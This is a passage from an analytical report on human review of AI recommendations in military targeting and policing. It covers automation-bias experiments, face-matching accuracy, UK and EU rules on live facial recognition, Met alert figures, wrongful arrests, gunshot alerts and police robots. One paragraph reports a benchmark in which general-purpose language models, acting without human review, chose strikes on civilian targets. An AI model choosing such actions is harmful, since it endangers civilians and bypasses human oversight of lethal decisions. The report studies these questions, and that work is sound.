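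A participant who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the adviser well, so the curve doesn't measure only automation bias, though it is often read that way. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer.

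In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could confirm the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The researchers describe the result, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

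These percentages understate the problem. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in roughly half of those. As a share of the rounds with wrong advice, the rates would be about twice as high. The paper's regression, which covers only those rounds, puts them at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these figures don't translate directly into d. If a participant misidentified the aircraft and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the researchers didn't count that as following the machine, because the participant hadn't switched, although the final answer was wrong.

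Cadets were also more sensitive to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so both advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets were relying on a description, which is sensible only when the description is accurate. The same is true of a missile battery operator who is told that the classifier has passed its tests.

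Military education may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't randomly assign people to West Point. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but the regression can't separate the effect of training from that of the year or of the kind of person who applies to a military academy. Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively prove the role of training.

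*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), an older review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives some reason for doubt. It concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The cadets' result doesn't contradict this, since they still switched to about one in twelve wrong recommendations in rounds where the correct answer was visible on the screen.

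### Matching faces

When police use face recognition to search for a suspect, the software compares a photograph of the suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces. Someone then has to decide whether any of them is the suspect. People are very good at recognising faces they know. They are less good with strangers' faces, though they tend to assume they are equally good with both.

Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled on screen, for example as "same" or "different". Most labels were correct. In all three experiments, people judged the pairs less accurately when the label was wrong. The faces stayed in full view throughout, so participants had all the information they needed.

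A candidate list is harder to judge than a single pair of faces, because the software has selected every face on the list for resembling the suspect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

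In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of specialist. Participants rated how confident they were that each of 20 difficult pairs of face images showed the same person. The score below is the chance that a participant gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing would give 0.50.

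| Group | Participants | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners, who make detailed comparisons for courts | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons such as investigative leads | 30 | 0.87 |
| "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Training probably contributes to the examiners' advantage, and so does selection, since people who are good with faces may seek out the job. The face specialists also had up to three months to finish the test and could use their normal tools. An officer who gets an alert about a man walking past a camera has neither that much time nor those tools, so the examiners' score is a rough upper limit on how well officers would do on the street.

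*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people's ability to spot false matches varies with the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration. One likely reason is that a better algorithm, or a stricter threshold for declaring a match, eliminates the easy mistakes and leaves the lookalikes. The share of wrong matches would then fall, but reviewers would be less likely to catch each one. A police force would therefore have to retest its reviewers after upgrading its software.

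A related danger arises when the culprit isn't in the database. The software can still return the most similar face it holds, which in a database of millions may be a very close lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) examines what happens when police show a witness a lineup containing such a face. An innocent suspect in an ordinary lineup need not resemble the culprit more than the others do, but this one is there because of the resemblance, so the witness's choice is much weaker confirmation of the match than it appears.

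### What helps reviewers catch errors

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but those rounds had both shorter deadlines and better-hidden aircraft, so either could be the cause. Both deadlines were longer than the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants as a legal minimum.

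Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure*, tested a deadline more directly. Sixteen participants, mostly students, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions on a computer and could ask the software for a complete plan. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions. The odds that participants asked for a plan were twice as high in that version, though the estimate is imprecise (between 1.16 and 3.42 times). The quality of the plans did not differ significantly. The software's plans always obeyed the hard constraints, such as the right warhead for each mission, so relying on it under pressure was often sensible. The experiment didn't measure whether hurried participants would have noticed a bad plan.

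The evidence on workload is more consistent. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This is a reason to limit how many systems one operator supervises. It also suggests that giving a reviewer a few more seconds per case will help less if the reviewer spends them on a second screen.

Explanations often help operators less than designers might expect. An operator who is shown why a classifier chose "rocket launcher" may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and fail to notice that the reason is bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. According to the same review, the most effective designs make people engage critically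 with the output and verify it independently.

Police experience might change how people respond to explanations, but there is little evidence. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a study of software that predicts where crime will happen, with 12 retired Dutch police officers as its expert participants. Some saw no explanation for the software's choice of places, while others saw one in words or pictures. With 12 people divided among four versions, the study can show how individual officers reacted but can't reliably estimate the average effect. Serving officers were hesitant to take part because of the debate over the EU's AI Act, which may be one reason so few experiments involve them.

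Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is one way to make them engage. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other methods, which were delaying the advice and making people press a button to see it. In a task with 199 participants, the three methods together reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants liked them less.

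A smaller experiment with specialists suggests a drawback to having people record a judgement before they see the AI's advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer over the task, which answers the objection that the extra step would slow people down. But committing to a judgement seems to have made them more attached to it, which protects against errors only if their judgement is better than the machine's.

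Horowitz and Kahn's experiment does not help on this point because everyone who received advice had already given an answer. Answering first may partly explain the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice. Operators who see a recommendation and a vehicle at the same time, as at the missile battery, might follow wrong advice more often.

A supervisor can avoid the problem by keeping the person's judgement separate from the software's. Phillips and colleagues averaged a facial examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's, each made independently, and the result was more accurate than the average of two examiners. In a police force, one person could compare the faces without seeing the software's score, and a second could look into the case whenever the first person and the software disagreed. This takes more staff and would be hard to do within ten seconds, but police rarely have to make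 an arrest based on a photograph that quickly.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject correct machine advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Reviewers who reject every recommendation will never approve a wrong target, but they will also refuse to fire at a missile heading for their own ship.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably overstate aversion. They appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. If so, participants kept their first answer in around nine in ten rounds with correct advice, and in many of those rounds that answer was presumably already right. The researchers say that their measure is only a proxy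 and can't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The figures therefore don't establish that operators ignore good advice almost half of the time.

Face matching provides better evidence. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock gave people the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. People did better with the system than without it, but in five experiments they were never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often missed its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly without help. The same reviewers can therefore trust a system both too much and too little, and a general instruction to be more sceptical would help them catch its mistakes but also lead them to overrule more of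 its correct decisions.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a similar result from an experiment by Green and Chen (2019). People with algorithmic advice predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

Some people reject automation because they think they can do better. Boussemart and colleagues had technically minded students plan missile strikes, and several refused to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. The best result under time pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved the plan for one pair of missiles. A simple choice between approving and refusing doesn't let people use advice as a starting point in this way.

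Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports only part of that account. The ship's computers had the right data, but Captain Rogers relied on his crew's false reports and may never have known of any correct advice to reject.

### Tests of models and of opinions

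In a benchmark that Drinkall published in 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions in 90 simulated crises without human review. All three selected civilian targets, with averages ranging from 0.90 strikes per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for LLaMA. The average expected harm to civilians, on the benchmark's own scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were general-purpose models without military adaptation, and newer ones have since replaced them. The results suggest what kinds of bad recommendation a reviewer might receive, but not how many a person would catch.

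The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues measured public support for military AI. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was linked mainly to views on fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Public support can affect which supervision arrangements a government is willing to adopt, but it is not evidence about how well any of them works.

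### From the laboratory to combat and policing

The pattern of errors in these experiments makes their results hard to apply. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. An army would be unlikely to field a classifier with that error rate, and people have less reason to expect errors when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An operator who has just approved 300 correct recommendations in a row may therefore be more likely to approve a wrong one than the aircraft experiments suggest. If so, more accurate software makes each remaining error harder to catch, although it may still reduce the total.

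Other differences could work in either direction. Soldiers and police officers know that a mistake may kill someone, which should make them more careful than a student earning course credit. They also work long shifts, fear for their own lives and have superiors who may want more strikes or arrests. A participant in an experiment can usually refuse advice without justifying the refusal to anyone. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could also order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Any resulting mistake would come from the procedure, and an experiment on individual judgement would not detect that cause. They suggest testing whole teams, which would better reflect how commanders, analysts and operators divide the work.

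Professional experience alone doesn't eliminate automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing, finds that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also trained, though partly in habits that made them trust the system. It therefore seems reasonable to infer from laboratory experiments that automation bias also occurs in the field, but not to assume that a figure such as 8.3% applies there.

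Research on courts shows how far laboratory results can differ from actual practice. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Studies of actual practice report that people frequently override algorithmic recommendations. Judges have experience, information from the case and a public reputation that laboratory participants lack. Similarly, a police officer who receives a face-recognition alert can approach and question the person, which might correct a false match or expose an innocent person to a frightening stop. Observers of police trials of face recognition have recorded what officers did after such alerts, but could not control which alerts were wrong.

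To test screeners during real work, airport scanners insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and supervisors record how often the screeners notice them. A police force could similarly add known false matches to the queue of an officer who reviews photographs, and remove them before anyone acts on them. An army could add false targets to a list that analysts check days before a strike. Testing the ten-second veto this way on a live weapon would be far too dangerous, because the missile would launch if the reviewer missed the false target. The army would have to disconnect the launcher first, and operators who noticed would know they were being tested.

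## Police recognition and alert systems in law and in practice

Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces of people walking past a police camera with photographs of people police are looking for. British police forces use it openly, with marked vans and signs, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures for every deployment. The armed forces discussed earlier publish nothing comparable about their targeting software. Outsiders can therefore follow a police alert quite closely, from the software's match to the officer's response, which may include handcuffing someone.

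### From a face to an alert

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal described how one such system works. Police compile a watchlist, and software converts each photograph on it into numbers that describe the face. A camera films passers-by, and the software finds each face, converts it in the same way and compares it with the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and if the score reaches a set threshold, an operator gets an alert showing the two images.

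The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police change it. Lowering it catches more people who are on the list but also produces more false alerts. South Wales Police set a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000. Even a rate that low can produce more false alerts than correct ones, because very few of the people who pass the camera are on the list. If the force counts false alerts against faces scanned, and 20,000 people pass, ten of whom are on the list, a system at the ceiling would raise about 20 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. At least two-thirds of the alerts would then be wrong.

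The operator therefore has a substantive role. In South Wales, the operator, a police officer, compared the two images and took no further action if they seemed to show different people. Otherwise the operator could notify nearby officers, who might speak to the person and, if appropriate, search or arrest them.

The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes two alerts in Victoria, central London, in May. After the first, officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. Police later said he was under court-imposed restrictions, not wanted for arrest. After the second alert, about half an hour after the first, two officers stopped another man, handcuffed him and held him at the roadside until a van took him into custody.

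### Four decisions

Before anyone put handcuffs on the man in the hoodie, police had made several separate decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it in British practice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Put cameras in a particular place | An authorising officer | Before the deployment |
| Put a person on the watchlist | Staff who compile the list, using criteria the authorising officer approves | Before the deployment |
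| Accept that a passer-by is the person on the list | The operator, an officer on the street, or both | After the alert |
| Stop, search, arrest or use force | The officer on the street | During the encounter |

The authorising officer gives permission for a place, a period and categories of people, much as the commander did for launchers on the road. British Transport Police's *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026) requires written authority stating the purpose of each deployment. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist*, national guidance for forces in England and Wales, this officer approves the criteria for the list. The Met's lists in 2026 mostly held 17,000 to 18,700 images, so the officer could hardly have considered each person. The permission covers only the search for faces and doesn't authorise anyone to arrest a person who triggers an alert.

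Forces divide the third decision differently. In South Wales, the operator judged the match first. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* gives that judgement to the officer who would approach the person, with the operator's support if needed. British Transport Police's *LFR Policy* (2026) states that "there will always be a human being making the decision to engage".

Accepting a match gives an officer no new legal power. According to a government letter published by the UK Parliament, the officer should first decide whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and then what action to take. The officer's powers depend largely on why the person is on the list. If a court has issued an arrest warrant, the warrant provides the power to arrest and the officer mainly has to establish identity. If the person is a suspect, English law requires reasonable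 grounds for suspicion and a reason why an arrest is necessary. Someone under court restrictions may be obeying all of them, and a missing person may have done nothing wrong. The alert can look much the same on the operator's screen in all these cases.

Even so, a mistaken alert can lead quickly to coercion. On 23 February 2024, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. According to the High Court judgment in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), officers near London Bridge stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. When brothers look alike, both the software and the officer checking the match can easily mistake one for the other.

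### The British rulings

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition at a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and a defence exhibition in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully, allowing his appeal on three of five grounds, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) reports.

One problem was that officers had too much discretion. The force's documents allowed a watchlist to include "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. The documents also described where officers had used the cameras, but didn't set limits on where they could use them. A "Silver Commander" usually chose the place, but the judges did not accept that the commander's rank made up for the lack of a rule.

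The force had also failed in its duty to consider how the technology might affect equality, because it had not obtained information about possible bias in the software. A lower court had been reassured by the "human failsafe", which required two people, including at least one police officer, to decide to act on a match before anyone intervened. The Court of Appeal replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, and even a careful operator could not make up for the force's failure to investigate its software.

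The judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected the argument that its use on the two occasions was disproportionate. Police could continue if they wrote better rules.

The Met adopted a new policy in September 2024. It permits LFR at crime hotspots, including places where people often go missing; for protective security, such as at major events; or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that this still left officers too much discretion. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy's rules on purpose, place, watchlists and senior authorisation, taken together, prevented arbitrary decisions.

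The court was judging the Met's policy, not the stop at London Bridge, which happened before the policy was adopted. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the judgment, that the claimants planned to appeal.

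No act of Parliament specifically allows LFR, as London Assembly member Garbett (2026) noted in February in a critical report, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. Police rely on general powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own policies. Computer Weekly reported that the government consulted on a dedicated legal framework until 12 February 2026. Garbett complained that the Met was expanding its use of facial recognition without waiting for the result. The consultation did not change who may authorise a deployment or stop someone after an alert.

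### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which does not bind British police, bans police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists these as searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

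A judge or an independent authority must also authorise each use, normally beforehand, under the European Commission's *Recital 35*. In urgent cases, police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. In Britain, a police officer gives the authorisation, rather than someone outside the force. A typical London deployment at a crime hotspot, with 17,000 faces on the list, would be hard to justify under the EU rule's three permitted purposes. In both Britain and the EU, permission to use the cameras does not itself authorise an arrest, and the AI Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a recognition system's output.

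Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In the version reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, this requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore drop the second check in policing, where a mistaken identification can lead to an arrest.

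Where the two-person rule applies, it may also require less than it seems to. A recital of the EU AI Act allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic logs may be enough to record their checks. If the second person sees that the first has already accepted the match, their judgements are unlikely to be fully independent, even if a log contains both.

The EU AI Act's rule on two-person verification has not yet taken effect. Amendments in 2026 postponed it, and *Article 14* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. Police who use live identification under one of the three exceptions already need outside authorisation, but the act will not require a second person to confirm a match until then at the earliest.

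The act treats searches of recorded images less strictly. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the general ban covers only live identification, not searches of CCTV footage or other recordings.

### What researchers saw in the control room

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's ten early trials and published their findings in 2019 as *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They had access to the control room as well as the street, so they could record what officers did with each alert.

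Officers in the control room rejected 16 of the 42 alerts analysed and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on. Four of the people flagged in those 26 alerts disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the alert was correct for eight of them and wrong for 14.

These numbers give a rough upper limit for d, the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation. Officers didn't stop the people flagged in the 16 rejected alerts, so nobody knows whether those alerts were wrong. If all 16 were wrong, and the four people who disappeared were all correct matches, officers caught 16 of 30 mistakes, or 53%. Any other assumption gives a lower figure. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone. They also found that some watchlist entries were out of date, so a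 correct match could lead police to stop someone over a case the courts had already dealt with.

The Met objected to the report and preferred to count errors against all the faces the cameras had scanned, which gave a rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations can be right, but the Met's figure mainly describes the risk to people who walk past the cameras. For a person whom officers have just stopped, the more relevant figure is that 14 of the 22 people stopped had been misidentified.

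### The Met's figures for 2026

The software has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 178 deployments from January to June, with 1,674 alerts in total and a threshold of 0.64 every time. The Met confirmed ten of the alerts as false.

| Deployments | Alerts | Known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017–18 | 290 | 208 (72% of alerts) |
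| London trials that Fussey and Murray observed | 42 | 14 (64% of the 22 people stopped) |
| London, January–June 2026 | 1,674 | 10 (0.6% of alerts) |

The comparison is rough because the Met classified its own alerts in 2026, while independent researchers observed the earlier London trials. But differences in how alerts were classified are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The change is more impressive because the watchlists are now more than 20 times as long as those in South Wales, which usually held 400 to 800 people.

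The Metropolitan Police (the Met) still calculates its false alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. On 26 June in Harlesden, one of six alerts was false, but the Met reported a rate of 0.018% because the cameras had scanned about 5,400 faces. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the previous year.

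The 1,674 alerts led to 825 arrests, 209 other outcomes and 624 cases of "no action". The Met does not explain why the outcomes add up to 16 fewer than the alerts, or define "no action". The first man in Victoria might belong in this category, since officers spoke to him and let him go. It might also include people officers lost in the crowd, chose not to approach, or could not reach because they were making another arrest.

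On two days in the record, alerts led to arrests at very different rates. Outside Tooting Broadway station on 26 March, 15 alerts led to two arrests, and officers took no action on 12. In Camden on 21 April, eight alerts led to seven arrests. An outsider cannot tell whether the officers in Tooting used their discretion well, the software found many people who were obeying court restrictions, or there were too few officers on the street.

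The most important missing information is how often a person rejected an alert, and why. The Met's table has a column for "false alerts unconfirmed", which seems the natural place for an alert that the operator dismissed without a stop, but it contains zero for all 178 deployments. Either operators never dismissed an alert that way or the Met records such cases elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible, because the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that four of the ten people in false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025 were not stopped. Officers may have recognised those four mistakes, or may have failed to reach the people in time.

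Without a count of rejections, nobody can calculate how much the human check contributes. The experiments on automation bias suggest that operators may be more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are this rare. The Met could publish each operator's decision, how long it took and what officers later learned about the person's identity.

The table also has no column for force, so it doesn't show how many people officers handcuffed, how long a stop lasted, or whether someone left in handcuffs before an officer discovered a mistake. The Met's claim that no false alert led to an arrest in the year to September 2025 is reassuring but narrow. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him but didn't, so a case like his would not contradict the claim.

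Eight of the ten people in that year's false alerts were Black, according to the BBC, compared with about 13.5% of London's population at the 2021 census. That is troubling even in such a small group, but it doesn't establish how much the software contributed, because the people who pass the cameras and the people on the watchlists may differ from London as a whole. The Court of Appeal identified the same difficulty in South Wales, where an officer had found similar proportions of white people among true and false alerts but didn't know the ethnicity of everyone who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert. A controlled test of the software with faces of known ethnicity would be better evidence.

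The Met's table also leaves out people on the list whom the cameras missed, because every known match in it began with an alert. To estimate the misses, the police would have to add volunteers to the list, send them past the cameras and count how many the software failed to recognise.

### Retrospective searches and wrongful arrests

Most police facial recognition starts with a recorded image, such as a still from a shop's camera. British forces run more than 25,000 searches of this kind on the Police National Database every month, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. A trained operator examines the candidate images, and an investigating officer then reviews any match along with the other evidence. Investigators have much more time to discover a mistake than officers using live facial recognition, who must decide whether to stop a passer-by before the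 person walks away.

American cases show that extra time helps only if investigators use it. In 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. State police ran a blurry still from the security video through a database, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. In their search report, they warned that the result was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

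The contractor's choice added almost nothing to the software's match, because she was comparing Williams with the same video. A magistrate had signed a warrant, so the police had formal authority for the arrest, but the warrant did not make the match more reliable. Neither the software nor the contractor had supplied evidence that Williams was at the shop.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. Facial recognition had produced an old photograph of her, and the victim picked it from a lineup. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the security video did not look pregnant. The officers who came to her door could see this difference but still arrested her.

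In *Arrested by AI* (2025), Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer of the Washington Post examined eight known wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches in the United States. They found that police had skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi, comparing physical features or following up other evidence. They also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking those people to the crime. The eight cases show that investigators sometimes treated a match as conclusive, although their own rules described it as a lead. The cases can't establish how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistakes never became public.

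Detroit changed its rules in 2024 as part of a settlement with Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match and a witness's identification in a lineup that followed directly from it. They first need independent evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the crime. This rule is stronger than a general instruction to have a person check the match, because it requires evidence that doesn't come from comparing faces.

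### Alerts that send armed officers

A gunshot alert usually identifies a place, not a person. ShotSpotter, which many American cities have bought, uses microphones on buildings and poles. Software estimates where a bang came from by comparing when it reached each microphone, and classifies the sound as a possible gunshot. A company employee reviews the recording and can reject the classification. If the employee accepts it, the police get an alert and can send officers. Those officers are armed, know almost nothing about who is there, and expect to meet someone with a gun.

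Chicago's Office of Inspector General audited the results of ShotSpotter alerts in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Between January 2020 and May 2021, the police received 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter had classified as probable gunshots. They recorded an outcome for 41,830 of these alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 (about 11%) of those. The auditors could connect only 1,056 alerts to a documented investigative stop.

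Some of the other 89% of alerts may have been real gunfire, since a shooter can leave before officers arrive and cartridge cases are easy to miss in the dark. The audit measured what officers found, not how accurately the system recognised gunfire. But it is good evidence that an alert alone gave officers little reason to suspect the people they met nearby.

The auditors found reports in which police cited the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. A resident could therefore attract more suspicion because microphones had picked up bangs on the same street the month before, even though there had never been a match to that resident for an operator to accept.

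A correct alert can also lead to a fatal shooting without justifying it. In March 2021, a ShotSpotter alert sent Chicago officers to a street where a man had fired a gun. One officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo, who had been with the man, into an alley. Video shows that the boy dropped a gun and was raising his empty hands less than a second before the officer shot him. Prosecutors decided not to charge the officer. The alert was the reason police were there, but the legality of the shooting depended on the threat the officer faced in the alley.

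Rejecting an alert may not prevent a police encounter either. In October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. School security staff, who had the authority to reject the alert, reviewed and cancelled it. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen before they found the packet.

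## Police robots and drones

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas, and took refuge in a community college. Police fought a long gun battle with him and tried for hours to negotiate. They then sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of C4 explosive and detonated the charge near him, killing him. Experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune (2016) knew of no earlier case in which American police had used a robot to kill someone.

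The means of force was new but involved hardly any machine autonomy. The robot was remote-controlled, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). People identified Johnson, decided to kill him, steered the robot and set off the explosive. ShotSpotter has more functional autonomy than this robot had, since its software at least classifies sounds.

The city's police chief, David Brown, told CNN that he had approved the plan (The Washington Times, 2016). He also said his staff had improvised it in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* describes 12 pages of training records, which contain no sign that the department had ever considered arming the robot. Brown therefore seems to have relied on his general authority as chief, not on any rule about robots.

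He argued that negotiations had failed and that Johnson would have hurt more officers. The second point matters more when police use a robot. An officer facing a gunman may shoot to save his own life, but a robot's operator can stay out of the line of fire, so the danger to other people has to justify the killing. A grand jury declined to bring charges in January 2018, but that doesn't establish that waiting would have been more dangerous. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, which would have helped outsiders judge that risk.

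### San Francisco's vote

In 2022, San Francisco tried to set rules for police robots before an emergency arose. The police had 17 remote-controlled robots, mostly for bombs and hazardous materials, and needed the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to approve a policy. Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence to the draft: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." According to Mission Local (2022), the police crossed it out the following week.

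Their replacement permitted robots as "a deadly force option" when the risk to the lives of officers or the public was imminent and outweighed "any other force option". The wording is loose because it compares a risk with an option, but it presumably meant that police could use a robot to kill only if nothing else would remove the danger. Government Technology's *San Francisco PD Releases Draft of Robot Deadly Force Policy* reports that Peskin voted to send the draft to the full board after the police argued that such situations could arise.

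According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*, only the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations could authorise the use of a robot as potentially deadly force. The statement explains that a robot might carry an explosive to breach a building or disorient an armed person inside. The department classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher class if it seriously injured or killed someone. An officer can't know the result beforehand, so it made sense to require senior approval for any charge that might kill.

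Police Magazine's *San Francisco Police Can Now Use Robots for Potentially Deadly Force* (2022) reports that the board approved the policy, with amendments, by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. The board reversed its decision before the end of the year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against armed police robots, describes San Francisco as the first city to change its policy to ban deadly force by robot. After the reversal, nobody in the department was authorized to kill with a robot, although the robots' capabilities had not changed.

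### California's disclosure law

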